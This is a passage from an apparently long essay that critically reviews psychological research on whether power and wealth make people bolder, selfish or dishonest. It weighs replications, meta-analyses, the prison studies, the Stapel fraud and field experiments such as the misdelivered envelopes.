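The third method of inducing power uses posture. Carney, Cuddy and Yap (2010) had 42 people hold either expansive poses, such as leaning back with their feet on a desk, or hunched ones, for a total of two minutes. They reported that the expansive poses raised testosterone, lowered the stress hormone cortisol, and made people more willing to gamble two dollars on an even chance of doubling it. Amy Cuddy's 2012 talk on the subject had drawn over 30 million views by the time SPSP, a society of personality and social psychologists, wrote about the finding.

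Eva Ranehill and colleagues (2015) repeated the experiment with 200 people. Those in expansive poses said they felt more powerful, but their hormone levels did not change and they took no more risks. The results ruled out an increase in risk-taking of more than about 6% of a standard deviation. *Embodying Power* added a dominant or submissive gaze in a preregistered experiment with 305 people, meaning the researchers had published their plan before collecting data. Neither posture nor gaze changed how people gambled or bargained. Khademi and colleagues reviewed the replications and found that only the effect on self-reported power replicated. Carney herself announced in 2016 that she no longer believed in the effects.

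Even the result that held up is hard to interpret. Most of these experiments compare standing tall with hunching over and include no neutral posture, so it is unclear whether standing tall makes people feel more powerful or hunching makes them feel less powerful. Participants told to put their feet on a desk can also guess that the researcher hopes they will report feeling powerful, which may affect their answers.

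One power-posing result counts against the theory. The theory holds that people act differently because power has changed how they feel, so it predicts that people who feel more powerful will act more boldly. Ranehill and colleagues used poses to make people feel more powerful and saw no change in their behaviour. Defenders of the theory can fairly reply that an odd posture doesn't change a person's actual rewards and threats, but neither does the recall task.

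### Two mock prisons

The most famous experiment with assigned power took place in 1971, when the psychologist Philip Zimbardo and his colleagues randomly assigned 24 young men to be guards or prisoners in a mock prison in a basement at Stanford University. Some of the guards humiliated the prisoners, interrupted their sleep and punished them with push-ups, and several prisoners broke down. Zimbardo had planned to run the experiment for two weeks but stopped it after six days. He argued that the situation had turned ordinary people cruel.

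Thibault Le Texier, in *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2019), went through the archives and interviewed participants. The experimenters had told the guards what kind of atmosphere they wanted and supplied rules and routines borrowed partly from a mock prison that students had run earlier. When one guard held back, the student playing the warden pressed him to be tougher. Guards also had reason to think they were helping the experimenters study the prisoners, rather than being studied themselves. Zimbardo replied that nobody had told the guards to be cruel and that some of them went well beyond their instructions. Both accounts can be true, but the experiment can't show that power alone made the guards harsh, because they were also coached to be harsh.

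Selection is a further problem. Assigning the roles at random made the guards comparable with the prisoners, but all the men had answered an advertisement for a study of prison life and may not have been typical of people in general. Carnahan and McFarland (2007) later placed two advertisements that differed only in whether they mentioned prison, and found that the prison version attracted people who scored higher on aggressiveness and authoritarianism and lower on empathy.

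In the BBC prison study, broadcast in 2002, the psychologists Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam put 15 men in another mock prison and did not tell the guards how to behave. The guards were uneasy about their authority and never formed a united group. The prisoners united after the experimenters ruled out promotion to guard, and they overthrew the regime on the sixth day. Guards and prisoners then set up a commune, but it soon began to fail, and some of the men planned a much harsher regime with themselves in charge. Reicher and Haslam ended the study before the new regime could start. They concluded that people use power oppressively when they identify with a group and a cause that call for it.

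Zimbardo objected that the participants were performing for television, and they may well have been. Each study followed one group of men in one prison, so neither supports a general law. Still, the BBC guards had the keys, better food and the right to punish, and mostly did not want to use their power. This counts against the view that a position of power is enough to loosen restraint. It conflicts less with the account of Keltner and colleagues, who expected insecure power to have weaker effects.

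### A shrinking effect

*When those who know do share* (Scholl, Landkammer and Sassenberg, 2019) reports a series of experiments on teamwork in which a promising result disappeared. The researchers expected powerful people to keep useful information to themselves. Participants became either managers or subordinates in an imaginary task, then had to solve a riddle about a monk's buried treasure. Each held three important clues that nobody else had, and chose which to share.

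In the first experiment, managers shared 0.8 of these clues on average and subordinates shared 1.7. The correlation between power and withholding was 0.24 in that experiment, 0.14 in the second and 0.09 in the third, and only the first correlation was statistically significant. Scholl and colleagues then ran two larger, preregistered experiments and found correlations of −0.05 and −0.03, so if anything, the powerful shared very slightly more.

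Across all five experiments, the correlation was 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero. Participants with high power consistently reported feeling more powerful, so the lack of an effect was not due to people ignoring their roles. Telling people to solve the riddle as a group did increase sharing, among both the powerful and the powerless.

If Scholl and colleagues had stopped after the third experiment, the average correlation, weighted by sample size, would have been about 0.15 across 435 people. That result would have been wrong, even though it would have looked like respectable evidence.

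### Pooling the studies

In the largest meta-analysis on power, *The approach-inhibition theory of power*, Sabey and colleagues (2025) statistically combined 1,712 effects from 813 independent samples, with 269,534 participants in all. They tested eight of the theory's predictions about emotion, attention, thought and behaviour, and judged the theory well supported. Power was more strongly associated with pursuing rewards (approach) than with fearing punishment less (reduced inhibition).

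The associations are real but not large, at least for behaviour. In their smaller meta-analysis of 154 papers, Wei and Jiao found that power had an average correlation of 0.17 with approach behaviour and −0.11 with inhibition. A correlation of 0.17 accounts for about 3% of the variation in approach behaviour. After correcting for measurement error, they estimated that the true correlation with approach lies between −0.14 and 0.51 in 80% of settings, so power might make people bolder in some settings and slightly more timid in others.

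The kind of power mattered as well. Felt power correlated with approach behaviour at 0.19, but actual position did so at only 0.09. People in higher positions were slightly *more* inhibited in the five samples that measured this, contrary to the theory. Wei and Jiao suggest that power has to be felt before it affects behaviour. Another possibility is that people who describe themselves as powerful on a questionnaire also tend to describe themselves as bold. For heads of state, the lower figure is probably more relevant, although the positions in these studies were mostly in companies.

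Adding more studies reduces random error, but it leaves any error that the studies share. Suppose each published study reports

*y* = *θ* + *b* + *e*,

where *θ* is the true effect, *b* is a bias common to all the studies, and *e* is random error that differs from one to the next. Averaging *k* studies shrinks the random part in proportion to 1/√*k*, while *b* stays the same size. The average therefore settles on *θ* + *b*, with an ever narrower margin of error around the wrong number.

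The sarcastic email study shows how large *b* can be. With 42 people in two equal groups, a difference has to reach about 0.62 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true difference is 0.03, as Ebersole and colleagues estimated, and journals publish only significant results in the expected direction, every published study of that size will exaggerate the effect at least twentyfold. A hundred such studies would agree closely, so a meta-analyst could easily conclude from them that power makes people much less likely to notice sarcasm.

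Real journals are not quite so selective, and meta-analysts look for signs of missing studies. Wei and Jiao included unpublished dissertations and checked whether small studies reported suspiciously large effects. They also calculated that it would take 8,620 unseen studies with no effect to make their result for approach behaviour statistically insignificant. But this calculation assumes that the effects in unseen studies average exactly zero, when some might point the other way, and it can't establish whether the true correlation is 0.17 or 0.05. None of these checks can detect demand effects. If participants in every study behaved as they thought the researcher wanted, a complete collection of studies would still give the wrong answer.

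Sabey and colleagues found that power's indirect effects on behaviour come largely through emotion, and less through attention and thought. This supports Keltner and colleagues' emphasis on positive feeling more than Guinote's emphasis on goals. It also means that extrapolating a powerful person's values by correcting their beliefs and giving them longer to think may do little about a change that comes mainly from how they feel.

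But it is unclear whether power makes people bolder by improving their mood. Even when experimenters assign power at random, they rarely assign mood, so good mood could cause bold behaviour, bold behaviour could cause good mood, or something else could cause both. In surveys, people may feel powerful because they are cheerful. To show that mood explains the effect, researchers would need to give people power while holding their mood steady, and see whether the boldness disappears.

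In *Why power makes people bolder*, from the W. P. Carey School of Business, Tyler Sabey, who led the meta-analysis, compares power to caffeine because it "enhances or ignites what would normally be there". He cites evidence that power is associated with more helping and speaking up, and also with more aggression and sexual harassment. If the comparison is right, power reveals or amplifies values more than it replaces them. Average effects can't establish this, because power could produce the same correlation with aggression by making gentle people aggressive as by encouraging those who were already aggressive. Telling these apart requires measuring people's dispositions before they get power, as Kim and Guinote did with dominance in two of their experiments, and then seeing who changes.

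## Whether power makes people selfish, dishonest or hypocritical

People hold back from speaking up and helping as well as from doing harm, so losing some restraint doesn't necessarily make them worse. To test whether power makes people treat others badly, researchers have to give participants a chance to mistreat someone, and preferably a way to gain from it.

### Supervisors who could reward and punish

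In 1972 the psychologist David Kipnis published an experiment titled "Does Power Corrupt?". *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"* (MacLellan, 2013) describes how 28 business students supervised workers from a distance. Half of the supervisors had powers such as changing the workers' pay or transferring them, and the other half could only try to persuade them. The supervisors with power tried to influence their workers 198 times and relied on persuasion in only 32 of those attempts (16%). The comparison mainly shows that people use whatever means of influence they have, since the other supervisors had no alternative to persuasion.

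Supervisors with power rated their workers lower than supervisors without power did, and the more often they had tried to influence the workers, the less they thought the workers were worth. Afterwards, 35% of them wanted to meet a worker for a coffee or a Coke, compared with 79% of the supervisors without power. Each group had 14 people, so the difference is six people.

The supervisors without power were also almost three times as likely to think that the workers' effort came from the workers' own motivation. Those with power more often attributed it to something external, such as pay. This suggests how power could make a supervisor think less of people without changing what she cares about. She offers a worker a raise, his output goes up, and she concludes that he works only for the money. He might have worked harder anyway, but she can't tell because she made the offer. If that is why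 she thinks less of him, better information would correct her opinion. The same inference might also explain some of her wish for distance, although a supervisor who has just cut someone's pay has other reasons to avoid him.

MacLellan tried to repeat Kipnis's experiment with seven students, but counted only threats as uses of power. The students used threats in only two of 28 attempts to motivate workers. Every student who could offer a raise did, so the result doesn't really conflict with Kipnis's.

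MacLellan also cites evidence against Kipnis's conclusions. In an experiment by Overbeck and Park (2001), people playing professors remembered more of an email exchange than people playing students did, perhaps because they felt more responsible for how it went.

### Leaders who broke their own rule

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, gave leaders real money to divide and a reason to divide it badly. In their first experiment they recruited 478 students at a Swiss business school and made 162 of them leaders at random. Each leader made one anonymous choice about how to pay themselves and their followers, who sat in the same room and had no say. Leaders had either one follower or three, and either the first three of these options or all four:

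| Option | Leader's points | One follower's points | Points for each of three followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 220 | 190 | 190 |
| Equal split | 210 | 210 | 210 |
| Antisocial | 270 | 130 | 170 |
| Very antisocial | 370 | 10 | 130 |

A hundred points were worth $5.60. The leaders never saw the labels "antisocial" or "very antisocial". Under both options, the followers together lost six points for every five the leader gained, so leaders who chose them also reduced the total number of points.

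An estimated 39% of leaders with one follower and three options chose selfishly. The share was 61% with three followers instead of one, 59% with four options instead of three, and 78% with both three followers and four options.

More power clearly led to more selfish choices. But a leader whose values never changed might behave this way too, because the extra followers and options changed what she was choosing between. Taking an extra 50 points costs a single follower 60 points, but it costs each of three followers only 20. Suppose a leader dislikes being better off than other people, so that her satisfaction is

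(her pay) − ½ × (the average gap between her pay and each follower's).

With one follower, she gets 205 from the default, 210 from the equal split and 200 from the antisocial option, so she splits the money equally. With three followers, the antisocial option gives her 220, so she takes it. Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge that their design spreads the harm more thinly, but reply that leaders who steal from taxpayers also spread the harm thinly. The fourth option raises a similar problem, since someone who would refuse to wrong a stranger for $2.80 might do it for $8.40.

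Bendahan and colleagues prefer a different explanation. In their model, a leader's satisfaction is

*M* + *gt* − *λ*(*p*) × max(*t* − *n*, 0),

where *M* is her starting pay, *t* is how much she takes, *g* is what she gains from each unit taken, and *n* is the most that the social norm allows. The term *λ*(*p*) is how much she minds each unit beyond the norm when she has power *p*. She breaks the norm if *g* > *λ*(*p*). They assume that *λ* falls as power rises, because powerful people are less exposed to norms and less aware of whom they hurt. If that is right, power reduces how much a person minds doing wrong, which comes close to a change of values. The first experiment can't separate this from the explanation in which her values stay the same.

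Their second experiment added a standard for judging the leaders. Before appointing anyone, the researchers asked 270 students what a responsible leader should choose. About 81% said the default, 16% the equal split and 3% the antisocial option, and the researchers announced these results to everyone. The analysis covers 168 leaders, who each made 15 decisions in three stages of five. All of them began with one follower and three options. In Stage 2, 72 of them, chosen at random, gained two more followers. In Stage 3, these 72 also gained an option that paid the leader 250 points (worth $5 in this experiment) and each follower 10, while the default paid the leader 100 and each follower 70. The other 96 leaders kept one follower and the original three options throughout.

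Nearly all the leaders had rejected the antisocial option in the poll. Of these, 13 of the 67 who gained power (19%) never chose selfishly in the last two stages, compared with 44 of the 94 who didn't gain power (47%).

Of the leaders who gained power, 81% broke the standard they had endorsed, but so did 53% of the leaders who gained none. Power could explain only the difference of 27 percentage points, and even that is probably too high, because the leaders who were about to gain power happened to be somewhat more selfish already in Stage 1. Among leaders who gained power, the estimated chance of choosing selfishly in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20% to 25% when they gained followers, which just missed statistical significance, and then to 39% when they gained the new option. Among the others, it stayed between 13% and 15%. Most of the increase therefore came with the new option,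 which tripled the reward for selfishness.

These leaders had said what a responsible leader should do, not what they wanted or intended to do. A student can sincerely believe that responsible leaders take the default without much wanting to be one. The poll also didn't cover the 250-point option. Bendahan and colleagues conclude that even honest people "rather easily changed their moral perspectives" once they had power. But the study measured those perspectives only once, before the game, so the leaders may have still believed they should take the default while they took more.

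### Hypocrisy and the Stapel affair

Hypocrites hold other people to stricter rules than they follow themselves. *Power Increases Hypocrisy* (Lammers, Stapel and Galinsky, 2010) reported five experiments in which power seemed to make people stricter towards others and laxer with themselves.

In the first experiment, 61 Dutch students recalled a time when they had or lacked power. Half of them then judged whether people may exaggerate their travel expenses. The other half rolled dice in private to determine how many lottery tickets they would get, so they could lie about the result. In the dice group, those who had recalled having power claimed more tickets. In the judging group, they were somewhat less accepting of exaggerated expenses. But nobody did both tasks, and the two misdeeds were different, so the experiment did not show any individual condemning cheating and then cheating.

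In the next three experiments, 172 students judged speeding when late, leaving income off a tax return and keeping an abandoned stolen bike. Some judged these acts as their own and others judged them in other people. Students with power were more lenient about their own offences than about other people's. In two of the experiments, those without power were harder on themselves than on others. In the last experiment, with 105 students, only those who recalled having power they felt entitled to showed hypocrisy. Those who recalled having power they had not deserved were stricter with themselves than with others. Lammers and colleagues therefore think a sense of entitlement causes the hypocrisy.

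The statistical evidence for a gap between powerful participants' judgments of themselves and of others is not very strong. The *p*-values, which give the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if there were no real one, were 0.02, 0.03, 0.06 and 0.06. If these experiments had had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, more than half of their *p*-values should have been below 0.01. In the accepted manuscript, the test results for the three middle experiments also imply 188 participants, 16 more than the text gives, though that may be a typing error.

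A year after the paper appeared, its second author, Diederik Stapel, was found to have been inventing data. Tilburg University suspended him in September 2011, after three young researchers he supervised noticed irregularities. According to Callaway's *Massive Fraud Uncovered in Work by Social Psychologist* (2011), Stapel would usually design a study with a colleague, offer to collect the data through his contacts, and hand over a made-up file a few weeks later. The investigators concluded that his co-authors had not known. Their final report found fraud in 55 publications, according to the University of Groningen's *Stapel fraud case a catalyst for integrity discussion* (2012). Univers' *Levelt* (2012) adds that the report lists every contaminated article and that the earliest confirmed case dates from 2004.

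*Power Increases Hypocrisy* seems to be unaffected by the fraud investigation. The publisher's abstract page carries no retraction notice. Joris Lammers, the first author, told Callaway that he had collected all the data for his doctorate himself, and the investigators did not suspect his dissertation. Tilburg's repository marks another paper that the two men wrote together, *Power increases infidelity among men and women* (2011), as not fraudulent. This doesn't prove that the hypocrisy data are sound, but the paper's known weaknesses are its small samples and its reliance on recalled power.

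The second experiment by Bendahan and colleagues better tests whether power makes people less likely to keep to their own standards, because the same people stated a standard and then faced a real temptation to break it. The results support that half of the claim. They can't show whether power makes people stricter with others, because everyone stated the standard before anyone had power.

People can also behave badly when their power earns them little respect. The Kellogg School of Management (2011) describes an experiment by Nathanael Fast, Nir Halevy and Adam Galinsky, which found that people who have power without this respect, or status, can demean their subordinates. This result and the hypocrisy paper's could both be true, since feeling entitled might produce hypocrisy while feeling disrespected produces spite. In that case, "power corrupts" covers several processes, and removing one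 of them would leave the others.

### The claim that power amplifies character

Scientific American's *An Important but Rarely Discussed Lesson of the Stanford Prison Experiment* supports the view that power doesn't corrupt everyone equally with a saying often credited to Abraham Lincoln, that the way to test a man's character is to give him power. Many psychologists now hold a version of this view, that power makes selfish people more selfish and considerate people more considerate.

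The best-known evidence comes from Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh (2001), as summarised by MacLellan. They used a questionnaire to identify people with a communal orientation, who connect power with responsibility for others, and people with an exchange orientation, who treat it as a means to their own ends. When participants divided tasks between themselves and an absent person, the exchange-oriented people left more of the work to the other person, while the communal people took on more themselves. Sturm and Antonakis cite this study as evidence that power's consequences are not always bad. DeCelles and colleagues (2012) studied moral identity, which is how central being a moral person is to someone's self-image. Bendahan and colleagues report that, in this study, people with a weak moral identity acted more selfishly when they had power.

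In *Out of Control!?*, Joosten, van Dijke and colleagues (2015) tested whether power's effect on helping depends on moral identity and self-control. They measured the moral identity of 84 Belgian students, and a day later asked them to recall having or lacking power. Some then did a task meant to exhaust their self-control, and the researchers recorded how much each student helped someone in need. As predicted, exhaustion reduced helping mainly among people who had recalled having power and had a weaker moral identity. A second study, in which colleagues rated how helpful employees were, found the same pattern.

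The result calls for some caution, because large replications have cast doubt on whether such tasks exhaust self-control at all. Moral identity was also "weaker" only relative to the other students. The average score was 6.2 on a seven-point scale, and a student one standard deviation below that still scored 5.6. Even those students mostly agreed that being kind and honest was important to them, so the experiment provides little evidence about truly unscrupulous people.

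Power increased honest leaders' selfishness about as much as other leaders', though Bendahan and colleagues had expected honest leaders to resist it better. The researchers measured honesty with a personality questionnaire weeks before the game, and honest leaders did start out less selfish. They also found no clear sign that power had more effect on leaders who were already selfish, whether they judged this by an earlier cooperation game or by the leaders' choices in Stage 1. These direct tests did not support amplification, although with 168 leaders only a large difference would have been easy to detect.

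Testosterone, measured from saliva, did make a difference. Power increased selfish choices more than twice as much among leaders with high testosterone as among those with low testosterone. Mead (2018) proposes that this happens because power increases people's sense of entitlement, most of all in those with high testosterone. The finding fits the idea that power affects people differently, but it isn't really amplification of character, because leaders with more testosterone weren't clearly more selfish before they gained power, once the analysis accounted for sex and personality. Testosterone also wasn't randomly assigned, so it may reflect some other difference between the leaders.

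The choice of participants is also a problem. Kipnis recruited business students, as did Bendahan and colleagues, and MacLellan cites a study in which such students scored higher than working managers on Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate people. If power does amplify existing traits, experiments on unusually manipulative people will overstate how much it corrupts everyone else.

### When power makes no difference to generosity, or increases it

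Zhu, He and Sun (2024), in *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, combined 106 effects from 48 papers, covering 14,871 people, and found that on average power had no effect on how willing people were to help, donate or cooperate. All the studies induced a momentary sense of power before measuring this willingness. The three-level analysis allowed for similarities between effects from the same paper.

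Experiments that gave people a powerful role had much the same results as those that only asked them to recall one. Culture made no clear difference either. The average effect of power on helping was −0.13 standard deviations in Eastern samples and 0.02 in Western ones. Published and unpublished studies also had similar results, so selective publication probably doesn't explain the result.

The average effect was zero, but the true effects varied widely, with a standard deviation of nearly 0.7, so power seems to have made people much more helpful in some experiments and much less helpful in others. Zhu and colleagues found that power increased helping by 0.75 standard deviations when other people could see the behaviour. When nobody could see it, power seemed to reduce helping by 0.37, though this was not quite significant. They also found that power increased helping by 0.72 when the request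 appealed to the helper's own interests, but not when it appealed to altruism.

Together these findings suggest that power makes people more generous when being generous benefits them. We would expect this if people had fixed, fairly selfish values and cared about their reputations. But the evidence for each condition is thin. Only ten effects involved visible behaviour, and five of those also involved appeals to self-interest, so it is hard to tell which condition was responsible. Four of the ten, including the three largest, come from a thesis and an article by authors named Yang. Each work reports two experiments, with the same sample sizes and proportions of women as in the other, so they may be the same two experiments counted twice.

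The table of individual results also has errors. About twenty rows list a negative effect with a margin of error that would only make sense for a positive one. If the margins are wrong, the conclusions stand, but if the signs are wrong, correcting them would raise the simple average by about 0.2, towards power making people more helpful. Either way, the meta-analysis doesn't support the claim that feeling powerful generally makes people selfish.

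People without power can behave badly to get it. In *In-Organization Ethics Power-Allocation Mechanisms and Members' Decision-Making Behavior*, students could win control over a sum of money by lying about a dice roll. They lied more when they could win more power. Their reports were off by an average of 2.6 points, on a scale from 0 to 10, when the winner would have complete control, and by 2.2 when the other person could veto the split.

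*Power corrupts, but control doesn't* distinguishes power over other people from control over one's own life, and links only the first to antisocial tendencies. Many laboratory methods of inducing power may increase both, which could help explain why the results vary so much.

### Whether "amplifies" could be wrong

To test the claim that power amplifies people's existing dispositions, researchers have to choose a disposition and measure it in advance. Otherwise the claim fits any result, because someone can attribute a powerful person's good behavior to amplified decency and bad behavior to amplified greed.

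Let *s* be how generous a person is disposed to be, and let *p* be 1 if they have power and 0 if they don't. Their generosity in practice might then be

*a* + *bs* + *p*(*c* + *ds*),

where *b* is positive. If power corrupts people in general, *c* is negative, so a person of average disposition (*s* = 0) becomes less generous. If power amplifies, *d* is positive, so dispositions make more difference to how powerful people behave. Both could be true together.

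For example, suppose that without power a generous person gives $6 to a stranger and a selfish person gives $4. If power only corrupts, they might give $5 and $3. If it only amplifies their dispositions, they might give $7 and $3, and the average stays at $5. So we would expect the meta-analysis to find no average effect if power only amplifies, but also if power does nothing. The spread could help tell these apart, because amplification widens the gap between the two people from $2 to $4. Researchers could check whether the powerful vary more than the powerless in data they already have, even if nobody measured dispositions. A wider spread would not prove amplification, because power might affect people differently for unrelated reasons, but the same spread in both groups would count against it.

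Even when researchers measure dispositions in advance, the theory is hard to disprove. Joosten and colleagues predicted that power would not make people with a strong moral identity more helpful, because they already help about as much as they can. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory compatible with power either improving good people or leaving them unchanged. Researchers can also choose which disposition to test, and they have tried communal orientation, moral identity, honesty, selfishness and testosterone, among others. If someone runs independent tests on ten irrelevant traits at the usual 5% threshold, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will appear to matter (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). A convincing test would name one trait beforehand, use real power and real money, and include enough people to detect a modest difference. The experiment by Bendahan and colleagues comes closest,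 and in it honesty made no difference to power's effect.

How quickly these effects come and go matters to whether they involve values. Foulk describes a field experiment in which 108 managers and leaders did an exercise meant to make them feel powerful on five of ten working days, and a neutral exercise on the other five. Foulk reports that the results largely supported Acton's prediction. Because everyone did both exercises, selection can't explain the difference. If a manager treats colleagues worse on Tuesday and recovers by Wednesday, most people would say that her restraint slipped, not that her values changed and then changed back. Someone who thinks values depend on context could describe the same two days as a small example of that dependence.

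Power can change someone's values even when it only amplifies a desire she already had, because strengthening one desire can reverse her preference between two outcomes. Suppose the candidate who promised to serve two terms cares twice as much about a peaceful handover as about being in command. If eight years in office triple her desire for command and leave her other values unchanged, she will prefer a third term, even with the same information. Amplification is therefore less reassuring than people often find it, since it doesn't mean that power only reveals who someone already was.

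## What wealth and social class add to the evidence

Most laboratory studies give people power over a few dollars for an hour or so. Wealth lasts for years, and researchers can estimate it from a house or a car, so psychologists often study the rich as a stand-in for the powerful. If the approach-inhibition theory is right, wealth should make people less restrained, because money, like power, brings rewards and makes people less dependent on others.

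But wealth and power don't always go together. A retired dentist with $2 million may control nobody's pay or freedom, while a poorly paid prison guard controls much of the prisoners' daily lives. Measures of social class also include education and job prestige, which could affect behaviour in other ways. Studies of the rich therefore test whether having plenty of money and not depending on others makes people behave worse, but not whether commanding people does.

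### Expensive cars and children's sweets

The best-known evidence that richer people behave less ethically comes from seven studies in *Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior* (Piff, Stancato and colleagues, 2012). In the first, observers hid near a four-way junction in the San Francisco Bay Area, where drivers have to stop and wait their turn. They rated the status of 274 cars from 1 to 5, based on make, age and appearance, and recorded which drivers cut in. Thirty-four (12%) did, and each extra point of status multiplied the odds of cutting in by about 1.4.

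In the second study, a member of the team waited to cross at a marked crosswalk. Of 152 drivers, 53 (35%) failed to stop, and each additional point in the car's status rating multiplied the odds of failing to stop by about 1.5. The results of both studies only just reached statistical significance, and the second study included only five cars with the lowest rating and 13 with the highest.

Only the study with the sweets randomly assigned people to feel higher or lower in rank. Piff and colleagues asked 129 Berkeley students to compare themselves either with people who had the most money, the most education and the most respected jobs, or with people who had the least. Students who compared themselves with people at the bottom felt higher up. The experimenter then showed each student a jar of about 40 sweets, said they were for children in a nearby laboratory but that the student could take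 some, and left for about 30 seconds. Students who felt higher up took 1.17 sweets on average, and the others took 0.60.

The experiment with the sweets is closer to the experiments on recalled power, many of which failed to replicate, than to a study of actual wealth. The students also had permission to take the sweets, so the result may show greed more than dishonesty.

The other four studies used questionnaires and online tasks. People who placed themselves higher on a ten-rung social ladder were more willing to act unethically in imagined situations and overstated their dice rolls more. In one study, 108 adults imagined hiring someone for a job that would disappear in six months. Their stated chance of admitting this if the candidate asked was about 4.6 percentage points lower for each rung higher they placed themselves.

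Piff and colleagues proposed a "values account", in which upper-class people behave worse partly because they approve of greed more. Adjusting for attitudes to greed shrank the link between class and worse behaviour by about half in the hiring study and a quarter in the dice study. But the questionnaire asked whether greed is beneficial as well as whether it is moral, and someone can believe that greed helps the economy without caring less about other people. In the last study, lower-class participants who listed three benefits of greed became as willing to misbehave at work as upper-class participants. If a short exercise can close the gap, the gap may depend more on which considerations come to mind than on what people care about.

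### Too many successes

The psychologist Gregory Francis argued in 2012 that the results were too uniformly positive. Small studies of a modest effect should sometimes fail to detect it, even if it is real. For example, if each of seven studies has a 57% chance of succeeding, the chance that all seven succeed is 0.57⁷, or about 2%. Francis estimated a chance of about 2% for these studies and took it as evidence of publication bias. The individual results also look fragile, since six of the seven main *p*-values were between 0.01 and 0.05.

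*It Does Not Follow*, a rebuttal of several such critiques by Francis, accuses him of faulty logic and cherry-picking. Someone who searches many papers for improbable runs of success will find some that happened by luck. Discover magazine argued that the effect could be real but exaggerated even if the 2% figure is right. The calculation also has to estimate each study's chance of success from the study's own results, which is imprecise with only seven studies. New data can provide better evidence about the effect than this argument can.

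Large surveys mostly show the opposite. In *A Large Scale Test of the Effect of Social Class*, Korndörfer, Egloff and Schmukle (2015) analysed such surveys, mostly from Germany and the United States. They found that higher-class people generally gave, volunteered and helped more, and never found the negative effect of higher class that earlier psychology had predicted.

*Are the rich more selfish than the poor* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop, 2017) describes more mixed results from a Dutch survey by Trautmann and colleagues (2013). Wealthier people reported more tax cheating and adultery, but also more volunteering and more trust in others. Wealth was not correlated with lying, stealing or accepting bribes. These results rely on self-reports, so a group that admits to more misconduct may simply be more honest.

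Whether the rich look more generous than the poor can also depend on whether researchers count households that gave nothing. In American figures that Andreoni and colleagues cite, 30% of households with incomes under $15,000 gave to charity, compared with 91% of those with incomes over $200,000. Among households that gave, the poorer ones gave 3.6% of their income and the richer ones 1.8%. If we include the households that gave nothing, the poorer group gave about 1.1% of its income and the richer group about 1.6%.

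### Repeating the studies

Direct replications have not supported the original findings. Balakrishnan and colleagues (2017) ran four studies of the claim about greed, and Clerke and colleagues (2018) ran another replication. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop (2021) report in *Higher socioeconomic status does not predict decreased prosocial behavior* that both attempts failed. *Social Status and Unethical Behavior* reports that preregistered replications of both driving studies, with samples large enough to detect the original effects, found no evidence that people of higher status behaved worse.

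The hiring study has had the largest test. In *Advancing the psychology of social class with large-scale replications in four countries*, Batruch, Sommet and Autin (2025) tested 35 hypotheses about class on 33,536 people in the United States, France, Switzerland and India. They gave each person a random selection of the tasks, and let the original researchers review the plan first. About half of the hypotheses held up, but the one from the hiring study did not. Higher-class people were slightly *less* willing to deceive the job candidate in the United States, France and India, and the Swiss result leaned the same way. The differences were tiny except in India, where the correlation was about −0.12.

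Among the same people, higher class went with more entitlement in every country except Switzerland, where it went with less. Lammers and colleagues had suggested that feeling entitled makes powerful people hypocritical, but in the other three countries higher-class people as a group felt more entitled without being less honest, at least in an imaginary negotiation. Batruch and colleagues measured class in nine ways, including people's sense of power, and the choice of measure rarely changed their conclusions.

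### The misdelivered envelopes

A rich person and a poor person who behave differently may care equally about others, because the same act can have different consequences for each of them. For instance, a fine for dangerous driving hurts a rich driver less. Andreoni and colleagues designed a field experiment to separate the effects of selfishness from those of being short of money.

The researchers chose 180 rich and 180 poor households in a Dutch city. The rich households had average wealth of about €2.5 million, more than 90 times that of the poor ones. A member of the team, wearing the mail company's uniform, put an envelope addressed to someone called Joost in each household's mailbox. The envelope was partly transparent, so the household could see a card from Joost's grandfather and a gift of €5 or €20. Half of the envelopes contained cash. The others contained a bank-transfer card that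 only Joost could use, so the household gained nothing by keeping it.

| Contents | Returned by rich households | Returned by poor households |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | 77% | 28% |
| Bank-transfer card | 86% | 48% |

The temptation of cash can't explain the gap for the transfer cards. Lost mail and not knowing how to return it are also weak explanations, because the mail company delivered 84 of 85 test letters intact and most people in a survey of social-housing tenants knew how to return misdelivered mail. The family's apparent wealth doesn't seem to explain the gap either, since poor households returned 53% of the envelopes when the grandfather's card described both him and Joost as poor, about as many as before.

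Timing provided a clue. Poor households returned fewer transfer cards as the weeks since payday passed, while rich households showed no such decline. In the 2017 version of the paper, Andreoni and colleagues used this pattern to estimate how altruistic each group would be without financial pressure. Apart from random variation, a household in their model returns a transfer card if

*α* − *p*(*w* + 1) > 0,

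and returns cash if

*α* − *n* − *p*(*w* + 1) > 0.

Here *α* is the household's altruism, *w* is weeks since payday, *p* is how much pressure grows each week (which can differ between the two kinds of envelope), and *n* is the benefit of keeping cash, minus any guilt. A poor household can have the same *α* as a rich one and still return fewer envelopes, because its *p* and *n* are larger.

The estimates fit that description. Estimated altruism was 0.78 for the rich and 0.85 for the poor, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The poor benefited much more from keeping cash (1.46, compared with −0.22 for the rich) and were under more pressure when deciding whether to return the transfer cards. The model implies that poor households returned about 66% of the transfer cards in the week of payday and 17% three weeks later. It also implies that, without any pressure, the poor would have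 returned about 80% and the rich about 78%. Andreoni and colleagues concluded that the two groups would probably behave alike if they swapped places.

This illustrates well how people with the same values can behave differently, but the estimate of equal altruism is weak. No household had zero pressure in the model, even in the week of payday, so the estimate extends the trend beyond the data. The margin of error on the difference in altruism was about 0.75 in either direction, so one group could be considerably more altruistic. The 2021 version omits the model and says that the data can't show why the rich returned more. The experiment still supports the conclusion that wealth did not make these households less helpful. But it tested only one small favour, and it can't show how people with vastly more money would use that money.

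Another experiment supports the same conclusion. In *The Misaddressed Letter Experiment*, Leigh and Leigh (2018) sent out wrongly addressed letters and got more of them back from affluent neighbourhoods.

### A small correlation across 471 studies

The broadest summary of this research is *Social class and prosociality* (2025), a meta-analysis by Wu and colleagues. It combines 1,106 effects from 471 studies, with 2,340,806 participants in 60 societies. Higher-class people were slightly more prosocial, meaning more inclined to help, share or cooperate. The correlation was 0.065, with a margin of error of 0.01, so class accounts for about 0.4% of the variation in prosociality. The result was similar for children, adolescents and adults, and for objective and subjective measures of class.

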